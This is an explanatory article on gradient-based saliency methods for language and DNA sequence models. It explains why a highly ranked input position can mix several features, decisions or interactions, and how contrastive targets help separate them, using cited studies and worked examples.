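# Gradient-Based Saliency for Sequence Models: What a High-Ranking Position Does and Does Not Show

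## What does a gradient score for a position measure?

Gradient-based saliency methods explain what a neural network did with a particular input. Each method uses calculus to compute how strongly the network's output would respond to a small change in each part of that input, and converts the result into one score per part. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap, with the highest-scoring parts in the strongest colour. Simonyan and colleagues introduced such maps for image classifiers in 2014, scoring each pixel, and Li and colleagues applied gradients to text in 2016.

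Sequence models take an ordered list of items as input, such as the words of a text, measurements over time, or the bases in a strand of DNA. A saliency method gives each position in the list a number, and people tend to assume that the model based its answer on the top-ranked position. Whether that assumption is justified depends first on what the number measures, which differs between papers even when their heatmaps look similar.

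### From a prediction to a heatmap

Language models are the most familiar case. A GPT-type model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in full. The model first looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary item. We write x_t for the embedding at position t. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, partly with information from earlier positions. The last layer produces a vector y at the last position. Multiplying y by a matrix gives a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

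Getting from there to a heatmap takes four steps.

1. Choose a target, which is a single number computed from the output. The logit of the predicted token is a common choice.
2. Run the model forward on the text, then run one backward pass. Training uses the same algorithm to find how the error depends on the model's weights; here it finds how the target depends on the embeddings.
3. Collect the gradient, which consists of one vector g_t per position, as long as the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the target would rise if the matching entry of x_t rose.
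4. Reduce each g_t to one number and colour the text accordingly.

The gradient is taken with respect to the embedding x_t because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount. Most vectors close to x_t are not the embedding of any token, so the gradient describes how the model responds to inputs it never receives in ordinary use. Concluding from the gradient what a different word would have done requires a further inference.

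In *AllenNLP Interpret*, a software toolkit for saliency maps, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) gave BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient." BERT ranked "nurse" first at 47.1%, ahead of "woman" at 16.4% and "doctor" at 10.0%, and the heatmap for "nurse" highlighted "her" and "emergency". Wallace and colleagues conclude that BERT used the gendered pronoun and the hospital word to arrive at "nurse". This appealing conclusion depends on the choice of target and the method used to reduce a vector to a number, both of which are easy to forget.

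### One vector, several scores

Each position has an embedding x = (x_1, …, x_d) and a gradient g = (g_1, …, g_d). Four ways of reducing these to a score are common. The table shows the results for two invented positions with two-dimensional vectors.

| Score | Formula | Position A: x = (1, 2), g = (3, −4) | Position B: x = (1, 0.5), g = (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | \|g_1\| + … + \|g_d\| | 7 | 6 |
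| L2 norm | √(g_1² + … + g_d²) | 5 | 6 |
| Mean | (g_1 + … + g_d) / d | −0.5 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | g_1·x_1 + … + g_d·x_d | −5 | 3 |

For the same model, the L1 norm ranks A first and the other three rank B first. Sorting the last row by absolute value puts A first again.

Each formula corresponds to a different imagined change. The L2 norm, often called the "gradient norm", is the rate at which the target changes when the embedding moves in the most effective direction. The L1 norm is, to a first approximation, the largest change possible when each coordinate can move by up to one unit. The mean describes the effect of raising all coordinates equally. Opposite signs cancel, so A's mean is close to zero, and there is no obvious reason to care about that particular direction in an embedding space. Gradient × input is the only one of the four that uses the embedding itself. It estimates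 how much the target would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the embedding. A's score of −5 means that the target would rise, so A's current embedding holds the target down. With the embedding (4, 3) and the same gradient, A would have scored 0.

Real models produce the same conflict. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a BERT classifier judging the sentiment of a film review that contains the token "eastwood". That token ranks highest in the sentence by the L2 norm and lowest by gradient × input. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to actors' names could find evidence for this in one map and against it in the other. Research groups have also chosen different methods, and Bastings and colleagues trace the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the plain mean to different earlier papers.

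### The score depends on the target

A more general notation makes the role of the target visible. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the whole output vector y and collect the effect of position t on it in a matrix,

J_t = dy/dx_t,

whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of y responds to coordinate j of x_t. Computing the full matrix takes as many backward passes as y has coordinates. One pass is enough, though, for the product v·J_t, where v is a direction in the output space that somebody has chosen. The score is the length of that product, ‖v·J_t‖: how far y can move along v, per unit of change, when x_t takes a small step in its most effective direction.

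Suppose position 1 affects only the first coordinate of y and position 2 only the second. Then position 1 has all the influence when v = (1, 0), and position 2 has all of it when v = (0, 1). For any differentiable target, v is the gradient of the target with respect to y. If the target is one token's logit, w·y, then v is w, that token's row in the final matrix. If the target is the difference between two logits, v is the difference between the two tokens' rows.

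With a logit as target, Liu and colleagues tested a small model, LLaMA-3.2 1B, on text about a person's politics. The gradient scores ranked "Columbia" as the main influence on the prediction "liberal" and "the South" as the main influence on "conservative". They also propose two directions that involve no particular token. One is the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole probability distribution most. They compute it from the curvature of the distance between the old and new distributions, because that distance has its minimum, zero, at the actual input, so its gradient there is also zero. The other is the direction of y itself. Lengthening y scales all logits together and makes the distribution more peaked, so this choice of v identifies the positions that most affect the model's confidence.

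Even the choice between a logit and a probability can change how positions rank. In a classifier with a single logit f and probability p, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of f. That factor is the same at every position, so the ranking doesn't change. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all logits. If a change at some position raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so that position can have a large score for the logit and a score of zero for the probability.

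A target that contrasts two answers avoids part of this trouble. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-odds of the answer HIGH against LOW as its target and multiplies the gradients by the hidden vectors at each layer. Positive scores then mark tokens that favour HIGH, and negative scores mark those that favour LOW. The claim "this token matters for HIGH rather than LOW" is much more definite than "this token matters", and a single map can support little beyond it.

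### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient norm and gradient × input measure different things, so their conflicting results for "eastwood" need not mean that either method is faulty. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how a small change at a position would affect the output, while gradient × input measures contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the current input at that position.

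Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a linear model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar returns more in the second investment. But if the investor puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. The second investment ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

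Ancona and colleagues use the terms "local" and "global" attribution, while others use "sensitivity" and "saliency" or "attribution". A plain gradient is a poor guide to contribution under any of these terms. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives a regression example in which the gradient assigned each linear effect a value close to one at every data point, regardless of how much the variable added there, because the gradient had recovered the slope.

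It is hard to establish how far apart the two quantities are in a nonlinear model of language, because nobody knows the correct scores. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a system with known equations, the Lorenz-63 model of chaotic motion, whose state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. They trained a small network to forecast the state a short time ahead and computed reference values for both quantities from the equations alone. Sensitivity peaks near the centre, where a slight push decides which lobe comes next. Two of the three variables are close to zero there, so gradient × input gives them scores near zero. Over 500 sampled states, sensitivity scores and gradient × input-type scores were practically uncorrelated, with r between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. Each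 type of score clustered with the reference values for its own quantity, which is good evidence that the gap arises because the two types answer different questions. Results from a three-variable system are weak evidence of how large the gap is in a language model.

Gradient × input has a weakness of its own as a measure of contribution. Its justification is the approximation

f(x) − f(0) ≈ x·∇f(x),

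which is exact for a linear model without further conditions and can be far off when the function bends between 0 and x. (Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along the way, is an attempt at repair.) The formula also compares the input with zero, and zero has to mean something. In weather data that researchers have standardised, it is the average state; among word embeddings it usually stands for no word at all. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the consequence: when one adds a constant to all inputs and adjusts the network to compensate, the plain gradient stays the same and gradient × input changes. A contribution is always a contribution relative to some baseline, that is, to a reference input meant to carry no information.

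*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, for networks made of linear pieces, no single score can measure both how sensitive the output is to a position and how much that position contributes to the output. Completeness, for example, requires the scores to add up to the output minus the output at a fixed baseline. Within one linear piece, the sensitivities are constant but the output changes with the input, so scores that satisfy completeness have to change too.

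### Why use gradients at all?

Gradients are used partly because they take less computation than removing tokens. Removing each token in turn and rerunning the model takes n + 1 forward passes for a text of n tokens, while a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length. Liu and colleagues timed an example on a single graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. Large comparisons depend on this saving. *ABLE* (2026), which characterises language models by their attribution scores over many questions, uses gradient × input partly because each sample needs only one pass in each direction. Gradients can also be computed for any differentiable model, so the same few lines of code work for a sentiment classifier and a DNA model.

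For language, the main alternative to saliency methods was attention. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, move information between positions by weighted averaging, and the forward pass already computes the weights, one per input token. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned the use of those weights as importance scores. They found that most researchers who used them this way wanted to show a model developer which input tokens mattered most for a prediction. A developer needs scores that reflect what the model used (faithfulness) more than scores that look sensible. Saliency methods are designed for that purpose, and they typically follow the whole computation from embedding to output. An attention weight reflects only one point in that computation, where the vector at a position may already contain information from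 neighbouring positions.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that attention weights often fail to correlate with gradient scores, and that very different weights can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not rule out attention as an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues built models whose attention weights hid tokens the models were shown to rely on. The lack of correlation seems the weakest evidence against attention, since it matters only to someone who already trusts gradients. Most of the evidence also came from simple text classifiers, which perform almost as well with random attention weights, while translation models perform much worse without proper ones. But even in translation, Ding and colleagues found that saliency matched words with their translations better than attention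 did.

The argument rests on the point about the whole path, which shows that gradients target the right quantity but not how well a local slope estimates it. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) combines the two approaches in a score for the next token's logit, using attention-based weights for tokens and gradient-based weights for the channels of the attention output.

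### What counts as a feature

Much of this literature is called "feature attribution", where a feature is an item of the input, such as a pixel, a token or a table column. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's internal vectors encode. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, the word refers to something inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four such uses: a single neuron, a direction in a hidden vector, an entry in a dictionary of directions that an auxiliary network has learned, and a node in a circuit.

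A feature is easiest to define precisely as a direction. If φ is the direction for "plural" and h is the hidden vector at some position, the dot product φ·h measures how strongly "plural" is present there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Attempts at a firmer definition have made little progress. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three and leans towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron". It acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular and advises against settling on one early. People may not have a word for every feature, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends a definition that does not require one.

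From here on, a feature is a property that the model represents or uses, such as "plural" or "negative in tone", whether or not anyone has located its direction. Tokens and positions are not features. In the sentence about the nurse, "her" is one token at one position. Feminine and possessive are two of its features, but the gradient norm for that position is a single number.

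## Why can one highly ranked position reflect several features?

Gradient-based saliency combines the features of a word like "her" into a single score, so we can't tell from the score which features produced it.

### A score is a sum over features

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the usual picture of features as a formula. Feature k has a direction d_k, and a strength a_k that measures how much of the feature is present. The vector at a position is then approximately

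x ≈ a_1·d_1 + a_2·d_2 + … + a_n·d_n.

Treat this as exact for the moment. Gradient × input then splits into one term per feature:

g·x = a_1(g·d_1) + a_2(g·d_2) + … + a_n(g·d_n).

The factor g·d_k is how fast the target rises as the vector moves along direction d_k. So a feature adds to the score only if it is present at the position and the target responds to it, and the heatmap shows the total over all features.

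Here are three invented positions. The last column is explained below.

| Position | Contribution of each feature | Gradient × input | L2 norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| C | +2.0, −1.9 | 0.1 | 2.76 |

Gradient × input ranks the positions A, B, C, even though the strongest single feature is at C, where one contribution is five times as large as any at A. A developer who checks only the top position will miss the feature that moved the output most. Sorting by absolute value doesn't help, because C still comes last. A word like "wicked" in a film review could behave like C if the classifier has one feature for the insult and another for the slang for praise, and their contributions mostly cancel.

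Position A has the opposite problem. Its score of 1.2 could come from three features, from twelve that contribute 0.1 each, or from a single one. (Time series have a plainer version of this: one time step holds several measured variables, and some methods find the right step but the wrong variable.)

Known features rarely account for the whole vector, and the remainder, r, adds a term g·r to the score. The split into features is also not unique. The vector (0.6, 0.8) could be one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1, or two features along the coordinate axes with strengths 0.6 and 0.8. The total g·x is the same either way, and the algebra also holds for directions that don't correspond to any feature the model uses. Researchers usually don't know the true directions in a trained network and, as Shi and colleagues explain, have to estimate them from the network's activations or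 weights, so any particular split is much less certain than the existence of one.

### The norm also counts features that are absent

The last column of the table assumes that the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, that every feature has strength 1, and that the gradient has no component outside these directions. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖g‖² = (g·d_1)² + (g·d_2)² + … + (g·d_n)².

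For C, the sum of squares is 4 + 3.61 = 7.61, and its square root is 2.76. Squaring removes the signs, so the two large contributions at C no longer cancel. The ranking becomes C, B, A, the reverse of the ranking by gradient × input.

The strengths a_k do not appear in this formula, though they influence it indirectly because the gradient of a nonlinear network depends on the input. For a given gradient, a feature counts towards the norm whether or not the position has it. For example, if direction (1, 0) stands for "plural" and (0, 1) for "negative in tone", a plural word with a neutral tone is x = (1, 0). If the gradient is (0.3, 4), gradient × input is 0.3 and the norm is about 4.01. Over 99% of the squared norm comes from negative tone, which this word doesn't have.

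For example, in a review that begins "The film was", a sentiment classifier could be highly sensitive to tone at the next position even if the word there is "long". The norm would put "long" near the top of the ranking, and a reader would look for something about "long" to explain its high rank.

The L1 norm has no comparable breakdown because it depends on the choice of coordinates. Two features can lie along the coordinate axes or at 45° to them. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating from one arrangement to the other loses no information and keeps the directions perpendicular. However, the rotation changes L1 norms. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) at two positions have L1 norms of 1 and 1.6. After a 45° rotation, these become 1.41 and 1.13, so the ranking flips even though the model computes the same function. The L2 norms stay at 1 and 1.13.

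### Features whose directions overlap

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

Take d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. A token that has only feature 1, at strength 1, has the vector (1, 0). If the model now reads direction d_2 to find out how much of feature 2 is present, it gets

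(1, 0)·(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6.

When this reading is the target, the gradient is d_2 and gradient × input is also 0.6. The score describes the model correctly, since the token did raise the output by 0.6. But someone who knows that the target detects feature 2 may wrongly conclude from the score that the token must have that feature.

A reading along one feature's direction is the strength of that feature plus a share of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. The added part is called interference, or cross-talk, and networks can filter out some of it with a threshold. If the output is the reading minus 0.7, or zero when that is negative, then a token with only feature 1 produces no output and has a gradient of zero, so the false signal disappears from the heatmap too. But a token with both features has the vector (1.6, 0.8) and a reading of 1.6, which is above the threshold. Its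 gradient × input is also 1.6, of which 0.6 comes from feature 1.

Shi and colleagues work through a more extreme case, in which two features share a single dimension. One has direction +1 and the other −1, so the hidden value is the strength of the first minus that of the second. The network treats a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. With features that are either present or absent, this fails only when both are present. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in one input in 10,000, which is a low error rate for storing twice as many features. But when both are present, the position looks empty because the hidden value is zero, which makes gradient × input zero whatever the gradient is.

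### How much interference is there in language models?

The directions a language model uses to compute its output logits must overlap. Llama 3 8B, an example in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each token has its own direction, so there are about 31 directions per dimension. If all of them had length 1, a classical lower bound on overlap implies that the typical dot product (the root mean square over all pairs) would be at least 0.015.

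*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured these overlaps in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After the vectors were scaled to length 1, the mean squared overlap was roughly one divided by the width of the model. At a width of 4,096, the typical overlap is therefore about 1/64, which is close to the minimum. This is good evidence that overlaps exist and are small on average, but weaker evidence about how training arranges features, because random directions would overlap by about as much and the measurement treats each output token as a single feature. The average also hides any pairs that overlap heavily.

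Small overlaps between features can add up. If 100 other features are present at strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.015, the cross-talk is about 0.15 when the signs are random and 1.5 when they all agree. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the total stays manageable on ordinary inputs because most features are absent, but an attacker can construct inputs that combine features in ways that never occur in natural data.

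The most direct evidence comes from a very small model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. At this size they could compute the direct effect of every input token on every logit, which is almost 17 million connections sharing 256 dimensions. The token "IN" has its largest direct effect on the logit of "utions", but "INutions" never occurs in the training text. The connection only ever makes predictions worse, so it is hard to explain except as a side effect of so many connections sharing so few dimensions.

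The direct path from token to logit is linear in this model, so gradient × input along that path equals the connection. A heatmap with "utions" as the target would show a large direct contribution from "IN", and a reader might invent a reason for it.

Most of the interference in the same model never reaches the output probabilities, but it does reach the logits, and a saliency map usually targets a logit. The connection from "IN" to "utions" changes the probabilities about a thousand times less than the strongest connections from "IN" do, because "utions" is hardly ever a plausible continuation. When Turner and colleagues deleted the 70% of connections with the least effect, the model's loss, its measure of prediction error, rose by only about 0.01 nats. The connections that changed the probabilities most were overwhelmingly helpful. But helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size,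 so a connection's size was a poor guide to its usefulness.

Results from a one-layer model don't show how severe interference is in a large one. Llama 3 8B has about twice as many output tokens per dimension as the one-layer model, which should increase interference, but individual overlaps shrink as the width grows. The same research group had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, went unused across millions of tokens. They suspected interference there too but had not tested this.

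Features may overlap because they are related, not only because of crowding. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models don't keep important features perpendicular, and use the alignment between directions to encode how features are related. The evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with corresponding human ratings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) connects the same idea to a practical problem: amplifying one feature inside a model often changes others by accident.

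If this is right, some cross-talk is useful. Suppose "large" and "heavy" have similar directions. A model that reads the direction for "heavy" will also respond to a word that has only the "large" feature, and since large things tend to be heavy, this may well improve its predictions. The score for that word would look the same as the score for "IN". A single heatmap can't show whether an overlap helps the model or is an accident. That takes a measurement on many inputs, like the one Turner and colleagues made.

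### One output combines several decisions

A highly ranked position can reflect several features because its vector can encode more than one, and because the output being explained can involve several decisions. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, point out that a language model has to get the part of speech, number, tense and meaning of the next word right with a single choice of token. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input usually scores the last token before the prediction highest, in this case "from".

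That answer is reasonable, because English requires a verb form in "-ing" after "from", which rules out most of the vocabulary. But "crying" and "walking" also fit after "from". "Dog" makes "barking" more likely than "crying", and "stop" makes it more likely than "walking", because walking is not something people usually want to stop.

If the logit is the sum of a part for grammatical form and a part for meaning, the gradient and the score are also sums of two parts. Suppose the model wrote "barking", and "from" contributed 1.4 to form and 0.1 to meaning, while "dog" contributed 0.1 to form and 0.9 to meaning. The map shows only the totals, 1.5 for "from" and 1.0 for "dog". Most people who ask why the model wrote "barking" want to know about the 0.9 that "dog" contributed to meaning. If a position has five features that each bear on four decisions, the heatmap shows the sum of twenty contributions.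 Yin and Neubig address this by using a contrastive target, the difference between two logits.

They also tested how well ordinary scores find the evidence for a grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across twelve kinds of sentence pair, scores for a single logit did not always pick out the deciding word better than random numbers did, either in GPT-2 or in GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. If each score mixes evidence for several decisions, that would explain the result. Alternatively, the models may have relied on a different word than a grammarian would, which the test cannot rule out.

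DNA models allow a cleaner test because researchers can build the sequences themselves. Proteins that switch genes on and off bind to short patterns of bases called motifs. Clusters of these binding sites form enhancers, which control when and where a gene is active. In *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*, Chen and Capra (2020) generated 30,000 artificial enhancers from twelve known groups of binding sites and trained a network to classify them, which it did almost perfectly. They then computed saliency maps for single neurons in the last hidden layer. One neuron had raised gradients mainly at the sites of one group, but neuron 25 had learned two different groups. A high-scoring base in neuron 25's map may belong to either group, and Chen and Capra could see this only because they knew how the sequences were built and had compared many of them.

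### Inner layers mix in other positions

Some methods, including the one used in the study of HIGH and LOW clinical risk labels, take the gradient with respect to the hidden vectors of a later layer. By that layer, attention has added information from other words to the vector at a word's position.

Suppose a network adds the vector at position 1 to the vector at position 2, so that h_2 = x_1 + x_2, and its output is w·h_2, with w·x_1 = 0.9 and w·x_2 = 0.1. At the embeddings, gradient × input gives position 1 a score of 0.9 and position 2 a score of 0.1. One layer up, position 2 scores 1.0 and position 1 scores 0. Both maps are correct. The first shows where the information entered, and the second shows where it was when the model used it. Printing the later scores over the words of the text is misleading because it highlights the word at position 2, which contributed only 0.1 of the output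 of 1.0.

Turner and colleagues found a feature in their small model that is active at line breaks inside repeated declarations in program code. The signal that activates it comes through attention from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", because the line-break token alone is not enough. Spaces and tabs receive about as much of this signal, but a negative direct effect from those tokens keeps the feature off. The vector at an active line break therefore represents both the line break itself and the surrounding block of code, and a high score for that vector could reflect either one.

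In larger models, the movement of information between positions is harder to follow, because no single component is responsible for it. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer transformer with several attention heads moving information in parallel in each layer. They trained an auxiliary network to imitate the attention in one layer using a limited number of features. When they allowed each feature only one head, the network typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They take this as moderate evidence that the model spreads the movement of a feature over several heads, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings from a lab meeting. One feature they found tracks positive or negative tone in sentences where a negative statement is about to be negated, and its effect changes sign where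 the tone reverses. The score of a word late in such a sentence can depend on a negation several words earlier.

Gradients at the embeddings avoid the mislabelling, since each embedding belongs to one token, but they combine all the paths by which that token affects the output. The gradient for "public", for example, includes its influence through the line break as well as through every other path.

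### Positions that act only together

All the sums so far assume that each contribution exists on its own. Some don't. Let the output be the product of two positions, each with a single number:

f(x_1, x_2) = x_1·x_2.

The gradient of x_1x_2 is (x_2, x_1). At the input (1, 1) it equals (1, 1), so gradient × input gives each position a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1, from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1).

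Each score makes sense separately, because setting either position to zero removes the whole output, so each position is responsible for all of it. Adding the scores therefore counts the output twice. With a product of five positions, the scores would add up to five times the output.

The sum f = x_1 + x_2 has the same gradient at this input, (1, 1), and the same scores, 1 and 1, so its heatmap is identical to the product's. The heatmap therefore doesn't show whether each position contributes independently, as in the sum, or has an effect only if the other is nonzero, as in the product. "Not" in "not good" is closer to the product, because its effect on the sentiment depends on the word it negates. If "not" and "good" are both highlighted, we still can't tell whether the classifier combined them or counted them as two separate pieces of evidence.

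The scores total 2 but the output is 1, so something other than addition is going on. This mismatch is a hint, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the threshold example above also had scores that exceeded the output (1.6 against 0.9) with only one position.

The product can also hide positions completely. At (1, 0) both scores are zero, and only the gradient norm shows that raising x_2 would help. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so neither method shows that the two positions matter.

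Real networks often multiply computed values together. Attention, for example, computes a weight from the vectors at two positions and multiplies it by content from one of them, so a token can matter because of what it holds or because it makes the model attend to something else. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* describes a similar problem in genomics, where networks learn nonlinear interactions between DNA patterns but attribution methods usually estimate the contribution of individual bases or motifs.

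### Two proteins on the same bases

In a well-documented case from biology, one position belongs to two features with opposite effects. The gene *even-skipped* is active in a series of stripes in the fruit fly embryo, and one enhancer controls the second stripe. *Transcriptional enhancers and their communication with gene promoters* describes how the proteins Bicoid and Hunchback activate the gene there, while Giant and Krüppel repress it. The repressors' binding sites overlap those of the activators. Because the repressors are present on either side of the stripe, the enhancer is active only in a band two or three cells wide.

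A base in such an overlap is part of both motifs. If a network has learned both effects, changing the base affects the predicted activity through both, and the two gradients add. If the activator's site contributes +0.8 and the repressor's −0.7, the base scores 0.1, much like position C in the table, and a biologist scanning the map for important bases would pass over it. If the target is activity in cells without the repressor, the same base might score 0.8. The difficulty is the same as before, although each feature here is a motif spanning several bases rather than a direction in one base's vector.

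When two motifs overlap, a high score on the shared bases may reflect both motifs or only one. *Evolutionary Mirages* reports that Bicoid and Krüppel bind to similar patterns and, in specific cases, compete for shared sites. It also simulates the evolution of enhancers that had to keep five sites for each protein, though none of the sites had to overlap. Overlapping sites still became almost twice as common as chance would predict. An overlap in a real enhancer may therefore be a by-product of evolution, and it does not by itself show that the score reflects both proteins.

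### What the ranking still supports

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that a vector carries some information about the feature, and the highest is an explanation that correctly predicts the model's behavior in situations the explanation was not fitted to. A saliency score does not reach even the lowest level, because it doesn't refer to any feature.

A position's top ranking supports the claim that the output responds to that position, whether the ranking measures sensitivity or contribution. The reasons for this response have not yet been identified.

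## How can features that share a position be told apart?

A gradient score is a sum over features, so telling the features apart requires changing what goes into the sum. One way is to choose a target that fewer features affect. Another is to score each direction of an internal vector separately. When features act only in combination, it helps to score several positions together.

### Comparing two possible answers

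The easiest thing to change is the target. Yin and Neubig take the gradient of the difference between two logits, one for the word the model predicted and one for an alternative the user chooses. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a contrastive gradient × input score is the ordinary score for the predicted word minus the ordinary score for the alternative, and anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

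Here are invented scores for "Can you stop the dog from" that follow the pattern they report:

| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| from | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

"From" has the highest ordinary score for every continuation but drops out of both contrasts. "Dog" then ranks first in the contrast with "crying", and "stop" ranks first in the contrast with "walking".

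A contrast can also highlight words that the ordinary map misses. In one of Yin and Neubig's translation examples, "You cannot bring your dog here", the model has to choose "votre", the formal French word for "your". The ordinary map for "votre" highlights only English words, none of which indicates how formal the French should be. When "votre" is contrasted with the informal "ton", the map highlights "Vous" and "pouvez", formal words already in the French sentence.

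Contrastive targets also remove the choice between logits and log-probabilities, because the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The choice matters a good deal for a single token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) scored the prompt tokens behind a model's answers to 120 questions. The rankings for the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order.

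### Does the contrast find the right word?

Yin and Neubig ran their test of grammatical choices with contrastive scores too. The sentence pairs came from a collection called BLiMP. They used automatic rules to mark the deciding word in each sentence, such as "that" in "Craig explored that grocery store", then checked how highly each method ranked it. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the marked word comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. (The others are the total score on the marked words, and the number of words a reader would have to check before reaching one.)

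Their text counts twelve grammatical patterns and their appendix gives scores for eleven. The mean reciprocal ranks average out as follows:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasing each word | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
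| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

Random scores do well because the sentences are short. The contrast improves every method on both models, but most of the gains are small, and contrastive gradient × input on GPT-Neo is no better than chance. Erasing words works much better on the same model and sentences, so the problem there seems to be the gradients rather than the contrast.

GPT-2's results split clearly by distance, which the averages don't show. Contrastive gradient × input beat the ordinary version in the seven patterns where the deciding word stood, on average, at least two tokens before the prediction. It did worse in the four where the two were adjacent or nearly so. For "that" before a noun, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary version. Those four are also the only patterns where the ordinary version beat random scores.

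This is probably because ordinary gradient × input tends to rank the last token first whatever the sentence, which is right whenever that token is the evidence. If so, its 0.98 does little to show whether it can find evidence. Yin and Neubig report that for most methods the gain from the contrast grows with distance.

They also ran a user study in which ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, across 4,000 trials. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs, they estimated that the contrast improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, a result at the usual threshold of significance (p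 = 0.05). A developer would most want an explanation when the model is wrong, but in the half of the trials where GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, students with contrastive maps were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What a contrast leaves mixed

A contrast separates decisions about the output, but several features of one input word can affect the same decision. "Dog" may favour "barking" over "crying" because it names an animal, because it names a pet, or because the two words often occur together. The score of 0.7 combines all of these. It also doesn't show whether "dog" raised the logit of "barking" or lowered that of "crying".

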